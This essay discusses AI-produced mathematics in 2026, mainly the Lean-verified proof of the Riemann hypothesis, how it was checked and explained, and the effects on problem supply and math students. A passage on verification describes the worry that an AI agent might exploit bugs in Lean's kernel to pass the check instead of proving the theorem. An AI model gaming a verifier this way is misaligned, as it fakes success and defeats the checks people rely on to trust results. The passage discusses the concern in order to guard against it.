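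Even with a simpler proof, computer scientists still have to work out which of their beliefs about hard problems they have reason to hold, and this could easily take longer than understanding the algorithm. The refutation also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, because the stronger version implied the original. Researchers had used the stronger version to argue, for instance, that no method can find the exact number of edits that turn one long string of text into another much faster than the known methods do. That argument no longer has any support, but the refutation doesn't provide a faster method.

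### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

Alpöge's argument came from months of expert-guided work with Claude, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine. Torres (2026) cites the report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a dated guide to the first reactions. Alpöge brought two ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude toward combining them. Claude then extended the argument into parts of number theory that Alpöge didn't know well.

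Alpöge first said that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that the text was about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which was still more than anyone was going to read.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Checking a major proof usually takes months, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but checking this one took about a day.

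### What the check established

On November 12, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem, does the code compile without errors, does it really prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean to do so? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on November 21, answers all four satisfactorily.

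The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so people had written the statement before anyone had a proof to fit it to. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Volunteers then put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

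To guard against bugs, they ran the proof through several independently written checkers. This had become more important during 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding flaws in such software. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small core program that every proof must pass, and in other checkers. People worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug rather than do the mathematics, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless asked to. Breitner had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory can be trusted to be consistent, and this checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

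A definition in the middle of the 17 million lines might also mean less than its name suggests. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the archive, raises this concern in its title. Suppose one file defines a "good" lattice so loosely that every lattice is good. Lean will reject any later step that needs more than the definition provides, so the final theorem is safe as long as its own statement uses the right definitions. But the name could badly mislead a person who opened that file to learn the argument.

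People still have to read the final statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause and notes that the lines about Dirichlet *L*-functions are the release's own, unlike the line about the zeta function. They concern zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. The statement would be false if it included real part 0, because some of these functions have zeros there. Restricting it to zeros with real part above 1 would make it true but worthless, because mathematicians have long known that there aren't any.

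A successful check also may not verify the argument in the accompanying paper. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but someone who studies the paper isn't studying the argument the computer checked. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

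The check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and the communities' statement leaves that to mathematicians. People used to learn a lot from formalizing a proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2021 to validate and clarify a complicated new argument of his. The volunteers had to work out why each step held before they could write it down, which nobody has to do when Claude formalizes a proof.

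Even so, certainty has practical value for readers. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems they had found with help from AI models. Anyone who spends a year on Alpöge's argument at least knows that it has no fatal error.

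### How far mathematicians can explain the Riemann proof

On November 20, Tao announced three AI-assisted results, ordered from most to least "digested", with this one last. He expected it to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to ask would help. Alpöge can answer only some questions, because he finished the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it. He plans to learn the rest and explain it properly.

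Other people moved quickly. By the end of the first day, a group reading the code had mapped the argument and divided it into 14 components in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sernau then found a shorter arrangement, and Rubinstein wrote an exposition. By the end of November there was a written proof of about 700 pages. Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code.

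Readers can follow the outline from Liu's introduction. If a zero lay to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, a certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* would both rise too high and fall too low. To rule out such a zero, it is enough to show that the sum never rises too high. *R* denotes the quantity that has to stay small.

The proof builds a large family of highly symmetric functions, called automorphic forms, by applying an operation called a theta lift about √*x* times in a row. It then estimates a kind of volume for the family in two ways. In very simplified form, if *V* is the logarithm of that volume divided by the number of dimensions, then

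$$A - E \;\le\; V \;\le\; A - \sqrt{x}\,R + E.$$

Here *A* is a large quantity that appears in both estimates, and *E* collects the errors. Since the lower estimate can't exceed the upper one, *A* cancels and leaves

$$R \le \frac{2E}{\sqrt{x}}.$$

With a suitable construction, the errors grow more slowly than any given power of *x*. So *R* is at most about 1/√*x*, which is small enough to exclude the zero. A symmetry of the function then excludes zeros on the other side of the line. You can also see roughly where the 1/2 in the hypothesis comes from, since it matches the square root in the number of theta lifts.

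The outline leaves out nearly all the difficulty. Liu needs about 230 pages for the lower estimate alone, and the full argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites. Holtz (2026) gives a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on December 2, but states that the paper doesn't derive one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. A reader of the short version can see how the argument would finish if that bound held.

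The 60,000-page and 700-page figures measure different things, because Liu can cite a published theorem in one line, while a Lean proof has to contain everything that isn't already in Mathlib. Even the 700 pages would take a specialist 140 working days at five pages a day.

Liu also acknowledges that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with drafting, reasoning and auditing. You therefore can't assume from the paper's existence that a person understands every step, though you might have a few years ago. Liu thanks a reader, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error, so at least one other person has looked at the work closely.

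The proof's method has been reused faster than the proof has been read. On November 29, nine days after the release, Liu and the AI company AxiomMath independently posted proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for two large families of number systems. They kept the overall strategy but reached the result by different routes. If understanding a method includes being able to apply it to something new, then a person or a machine had understood this one. It is impossible to tell from the papers how much of that understanding was human.

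Mathematicians have also started explaining the proof to one another. On December 1, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A few days earlier, at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 had written *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an illustrated introduction with a chapter on the proof. Scott Aaronson, though, expects it to take years to distill the ideas. The Cambridge talk may not contradict him, since an hour is enough to convey the outline of the proof but not all 230 pages.

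### How long it took, and who did it

The table shows the delay between each result and the first efforts to explain it. It also includes an earlier result by Claude, that more than 67.25% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line and are simple, meaning that each counts only once. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave a talk about that result in Bonn for a general mathematical audience.

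| Result | First efforts to explain it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No zeros above 7/8, and no Siegel zeros | Calegari's digest, then Tao's sketch | 2 and 13 days |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Simpler proofs by several researchers | Days |
| Riemann hypothesis | A map of the argument, then Liu's written proof | Same day, then about 10 days |
| More than 67.25% of zeros on the line | Lamzouri's talk | About 3 weeks |

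These delays are far shorter than the years Collas predicted, but Collas was thinking of the whole process of understanding a proof well enough to build on it, which nobody could have finished in two months. Quick early progress also doesn't mean the rest will follow soon. Mathematicians grasped the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem early, but half a century later they were still looking for a more illuminating proof.

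The explanations came mostly from established specialists, often with help from AI. These specialists also had an unusually good reason to write them, since anyone who explains the Riemann hypothesis will have readers all over the world. Perhaps only a few people would read an explanation of result number 240 in OpenAI's repository.

So the cases are not typical. Three of the four concern the zeta function, and the fourth concerns a hypothesis that many researchers relied on. These results are famous, which is why people hear about them and also why others work to understand them. Alpöge's proof also had an author who had worked on it for months, while most of the October results have only a prompt. The cases show that mathematicians can explain parts of a difficult machine-made proof within weeks if enough of them want to. They provide almost no evidence about the other 370 or so results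 from October.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether human understanding follows a machine-made proof by drawing 60 of the 372 October results at random and following each for a year. They would record whether anyone outside OpenAI had given a talk on the proof, published a simpler version, or used its method in a later paper. Citing the theorem wouldn't count, because people can do that without reading the proof. Citations in other AI-generated papers wouldn't count either.

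If people had digested 15 of the 60, the share for the whole release would be about 25%, give or take ten percentage points. If they had digested none, the share would very probably be below 5%. Either result would be much more informative than another famous example.

The figure would mean little without a comparison, because many papers by people also go unread and uncited. The researchers should match each AI result with a human-written preprint from the same field and month. If the two groups did equally well, the problem would be the number of papers rather than who or what wrote them. If the human papers did much better, that would support the view that a proof needs an author who understood it.

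A talk or a simplified proof is also weaker evidence of understanding now, because AI can prepare both. The researchers could therefore question whoever explained each result, much as Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to do. They might ask which assumption the proof doesn't need, or where it would fail if the problem changed slightly.

All this would cost money. If nobody had read a result after a year, the researchers could pay a specialist to try, to find out whether it was unreadable or merely uninteresting. At two weeks for each of 60 results, this would take 120 weeks of work. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on major results produced by AI, and it could choose some of the topics by lottery.

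## Are good problems and trained mathematicians running short?

AI might use up fruitful problems faster than anyone finds new ones, or it might take away the problems on which students learn to do research. Either kind of damage would be harder to undo than a backlog of unread proofs, which mathematicians could eventually work through. Either would also slow later progress even if every machine-made proof were correct and well explained, and so would justify Tao's words "actively harmful".

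### How an infinite supply can run short

On September 8, Tao described the mining of good open problems as "non-renewable" and warned that they could become scarce. A month later at Caltech, he seemed to contradict this, saying that the space of mathematical problems is infinite, so the frontiers of mathematics "will always continue to expand".

He had reconciled them in the September post by comparing mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can write down an open problem, such as finding the digit of pi in position $10^{10^{10}}$, but solving that one probably wouldn't teach anyone anything. Most possible problems are like this, because they don't connect to other questions or are too easy or too hard for people to learn much by trying them with the techniques they have.

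A fruitful problem is therefore usually a little too hard for existing methods. People often discover that a problem is fruitful only after working on it for years and finding that the obstacle matters elsewhere too, so a well-tested problem is hard to replace.

In the same thread, Tao added that AI has "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. An experienced mathematician could once tell roughly which questions in a field were routine and which were hopeless, and look for good ones in between. Now a model may solve many of those in-between questions in an hour. Nobody can say clearly which problems AI can and can't solve, partly because the models change so fast and companies don't disclose their failures. According to OpenAI (2026), Tao expected in March that choosing the right problem would become the scarce skill. By September he was worried about whether there would be enough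 promising problems to choose from.

In the invented example from earlier, mathematicians could digest up to 120 results a year, and AI raised the number of problems solved each year from 100 to 1,000. Suppose every solved problem was a good one and each digested solution leads to one new good problem. Before AI, mathematicians solve 100 problems a year, digest all the solutions and get 100 new problems, so the supply stays level. With AI, the supply loses 1,000 problems a year and gains 120, so a stock of 5,000 would last less than six years. To keep the supply level, each digested solution would have to lead to more than eight new problems, or people and machines would have to find good problems some other way.

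*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that the professional Go players whom AI overtook don't have this difficulty. They can keep playing each other however strong the machines become, but once somebody proves a theorem, it stays proven.

### What has happened to the supply since September

OpenAI's October 6 release may be only weak evidence for the lecture's claim that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive computation. The model failed on about 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each solution at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI spent about as much on each failure, it made only a modest effort on the unsolved problems. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate may depend heavily on which problems the company chooses.

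The Millennium Prize Problems are a harder test. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), people had solved one of the seven before 2026, and two more were solved this year with the help of AI. Despite the most productive year in the history of mathematics, four remained open in late November: P versus NP, the Yang–Mills mass gap, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. But the two solutions came less than eleven weeks apart, and nobody outside the companies knows how hard they tried to solve the other four, so I wouldn't infer much about 2027 from those still being open.

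A broader list shows the same mixture. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by importance. Its October 6 edition marks 238 of the 500 as open and another 243 as open with some special cases solved. OpenAI's release included 90 problems from the list, or 18% of it in one day, which leaves more than 400. A top-500 list always has 500 entries, though, so to measure depletion you would have to follow one fixed list for several years. The ranking also doesn't consider how fruitful a problem is, which is different from its importance.

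Averages like these don't show what happened to particular fields. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on models from statistical physics. Duminil-Copin found that the October release included claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, even in grant proposals. He had expected a few of them, but "not all of them. Not all at once." A student who joined his field in September to work on one of those problems would have needed a new one by October. In contrast, the central questions of the Langlands program were almost untouched.

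### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

In one small area, the study of elliptic curves, outsiders can see how far AI has got and how it got there. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians look for solutions where *x* and *y* are both fractions. The curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2, for example, has the solution (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution, (129/100, 383/1000). By drawing more lines and flipping points across the horizontal axis, you can get every such solution on this curve from (3, 5). A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points you need to produce all its solutions in fractions, so this curve has rank 1.

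Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts the search for higher ones. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, the search had taken mathematicians years, but Claude beat the record in days. On October 17, the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a curve of rank at least 32, and exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) lists 32 independent points on this curve, whose equation has constants of 71 and 106 digits.

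The new curves all come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Searchers have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. Lewis Combes of the University of Sydney, who helped to find one of them, had half expected a new record every week after August. When that didn't happen, he took it as a sign that no human or machine has a method for making ranks as high as they like.

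This supports Tao's claim that some problems stay unsolved even with enormous amounts of computing. AI helped people set three more records using a twenty-year-old idea. But the record is only a proxy for the underlying question, which seems to need a new idea, and AI hadn't supplied one by late November.

It is less clear that anybody has used anything up. For decades Elkies's surface was the only one useful for finding these curves. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who works on microchips at Samsung, has found several others that are similarly good. So the searchers have been adding places to look as well as using them.

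### Whether an answered problem is used up

Calegari cites the study of finite simple groups as a precedent for a field fading after its great problem was solved. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for classifying these groups, and in 1983 he declared the classification complete, but other mathematicians needed two more decades to fill one gap. Interest in the subject then cooled, though rich questions remained. John Conway's favorite was why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists.

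In 1983, few people wanted to ask questions in group theory, much as few had wanted to in foliations after Thurston's early theorems. Calegari proposes that mathematicians stop declaring such subjects finished and hire people who return to the lines of research that a quick solution bypassed. If he is right, mathematicians would be causing part of any shortage themselves, and could prevent that part without help from AI companies.

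He also has an example of an answered problem that is still fruitful. It concerns the sum

$$\zeta(3) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \frac{1}{4^3} + \cdots \approx 1.202.$$

In 1978 Roger Apéry proved that ζ(3), the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes of the positive integers, is irrational. Calegari says the proof has inspired him for more than thirty years because it hints at a hidden connection between two areas of mathematics, and that the conclusion matters much less to him. So a solved problem can keep producing ideas, unlike a mineral deposit, which mining uses up. But mathematicians could study Apéry's proof closely, and a proof that nobody reads won't inspire anyone.

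AI may also solve follow-up problems before people get to them. Solvers needed only nine days to extend the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to other number systems, far less time than a doctoral student would need to do the same work for a thesis.

But AI sometimes turns up questions that nobody had thought to ask. In the fall of 2025, five mathematicians wanted to know how large a certain measure of complexity could get when comparing two ways of shuffling a deck of cards. As Quanta Magazine reported in April, they gave the task to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which wrote a program of about 50 lines. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of 2, the program shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians worked out what those lines did and found that the shuffles formed enormous cubes in many dimensions. Geordie Williamson said the structure had been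 "in front of our nose" for 50 years. AlphaEvolve was searching for something else, and people had to recognize that the cubes were interesting.

Other sciences can supply problems too. Auffinger (2026) says in *Open problems, open mathematics* that many of the questions biologists ask need new mathematics. Knot theory has helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA, and studying how gene frequencies drift led to new kinds of random process. In physics, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma recently derived an equation for the behavior of a thin gas from the collisions of hard spheres, after years of very intricate work. Buckmaster hopes AI will help mathematicians rigorously derive more of physics, and thinks language models could make similar derivations possible for theories where they would be too hard to do by hand. Somebody already wants the answers to problems like these, so mathematicians needn't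 wait decades to learn whether the problems matter.

Gireeja Ranade of the University of California, Berkeley, expects machines to take over this work too. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) predicts that companies will soon build benchmarks for "asking good questions" and train models to do well on them. That could relieve a shortage of problems, though it would leave students with one fewer skill to master.

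### What supervisors say about their students

Ranade describes a student who came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement to talk about it, saying "I really need some therapy." Another no longer felt like trying, because the models could do everything from a prompt. Undergraduates in Ranade's lab used to apply for doctoral programs, but many now prefer to go straight into industry. Lozano-Robledo knows of students who were heading for graduate school in mathematics a year ago and are now considering careers as distant as law. He fears losing "an entire generation of mathematicians". Experts who spoke to the New York Times also expected graduate students to suffer most, according to The Straits Times.

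Auffinger, who teaches at Northwestern University, reports that by September 22 colleagues had told him they would stop posting their papers on the main public preprint server. He also reports that trainees were rushing papers out for fear that somebody else would quickly carry out a strategy they had outlined, and that he had begun advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. Two weeks earlier, Tao had said the incentives might encourage this kind of secrecy. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the change had begun.

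None of these three gives figures, and distressed students are more likely to write to a professor than contented ones. Some who leave may be doing so for higher pay. Mathematicians were already moving to OpenAI, Google and new companies in the spring, before the results that caused alarm in September. Ernest Ryu of Tao's university used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method, and within months he took leave to work at OpenAI.

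Application numbers will help show whether students are being discouraged, but not immediately. Most American doctoral programs take applications in December and January, so students who changed their minds this fall will first show up in the figures for 2027. Those figures will also be hard to interpret, because several American universities had already cut doctoral places in 2025 over uncertain federal funding. A drop in applications from strong undergraduates would be better evidence of discouragement than a drop in enrollment, which depends on how many places a department can pay for.

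### Why losing students could matter

For a thesis, a supervisor needs a new problem that a beginner can solve in three or four years. In many fields, AI has made these problems of middling difficulty easy. Students can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, as they do from textbook exercises, provided they don't look up the answer. But they lose the chance to publish it, along with practice at working on a question when nobody knows whether it has an answer.

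To adapt, Etingof and Gerovitch propose basing graduate education more on talks, oral examinations, mentoring and group work. In the announcement that Tao quotes, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences also includes education and skills among its priorities. Neither is evidence that departments have changed their training.

Ranade argues that mathematics has to train tens of thousands of students to find out who the best are, just as basketball needs school and neighborhood teams to produce one Steph Curry. Ranade trained for the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager, didn't make the team and became a professor anyway. Parents and universities encouraged students like that because mathematics was a safe route to a steady job. If it stops being safe, each student who chooses another career may be making a sensible decision, but society could lose people it needs. This is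 the "public goods problem" of Ranade's title.

Sahai argues that AI will increase the need for trained people. He imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year trying to understand one set of machine-made ideas. Assigning a group of five to each of the 372 October results would occupy 1,860 people. Sahai anticipates the objection that AI will let fewer people do the same work, and replies that deep understanding takes human time however good the tools are. His argument shows that the work would be useful but not that anyone will pay for it, and students deciding what to do next year need to know whether they would be paid.

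Etingof and Gerovitch are fairly reassuring about jobs. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics positions with money that universities generally can't use for anything else, and teaching changes slowly. People with doctorates in mathematics have also done very well outside universities, though largely because of analytical skills that AI now partly has. But even if the jobs last, students may not train for them if they expect them to disappear. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes one version of this worry: "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

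### Skills to keep and skills to lose

At Harvard in November, Tao advised students to sort their skills into two buckets, according to Harvard FAS. One is for skills "that you want to keep for yourself" and the other is for skills they are willing to lose to get the job done. Tao puts most coding and literature searches in the second.

That advice is easier for Tao to follow than for a student. Tao learned to search the literature long before he handed the job to a machine, and he can tell when the results look wrong. A first-year student may not know which skills the others depend on. A student who skips twenty irrelevant papers saves a great deal of time, but may miss a remark in one of them that would have suggested a thesis. The Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh similarly worried in the spring that mathematicians would lose direct experience of mathematical understanding.

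An experiment with much younger students found evidence of this. In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

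So students can do better work with AI while learning less, and the design of the tool makes a large difference. But the experiment covered teenagers learning standard material over a few sessions. It doesn't show whether a doctoral student who uses AI for four years becomes a weaker mathematician, or whether a professor who stops writing code loses anything that matters. A department could study the first question by examining students orally, without AI, at the start and end of their doctorates, and comparing those who had used AI in different ways.

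### More people and harder problems

AI also opens research to people who couldn't do it before. Buckmaster points out that the public couldn't use Deep Blue, a supercomputer, while a phone now plays much stronger chess. Players anywhere could prepare with the best analysis in the world, which produced the most international generation of top players ever. He expects falling costs to do something similar for mathematics, and thinks today's graduate students and postdocs will shape what it becomes. Tao also said in March that he hoped to see more leadership from junior mathematicians.

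Samuel Li, an amateur who shares a world record with a Harvard professor, is a good early example. Professionals have also found it easier to work outside their specialties. When Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and their colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the right area might have needed months for any one of these, whereas the team took a day or two, despite not being experts in many of the areas. Williamson can now run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks, although most of the time it doesn't work.

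A student with those tools could attempt a much more ambitious thesis. Calegari hopes for this because he has watched too many mathematicians struggle to explain to anyone outside their field why their work is interesting. As a young mathematician planning to study number theory, he was surrounded by experts on three-dimensional spaces, and he says the exposure helped his career immeasurably. Most students don't have both kinds of expert nearby, but they can use a model to get an introduction to a second field.

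Chess players prepare with engines, but their opponents still can't use one during a tournament game. Mathematics students lack that protection, so a student who uses AI to find a promising problem may be competing with a company that has a better model. That is why Buckmaster puts as much weight on protecting young mathematicians' ideas as on giving them access to AI.
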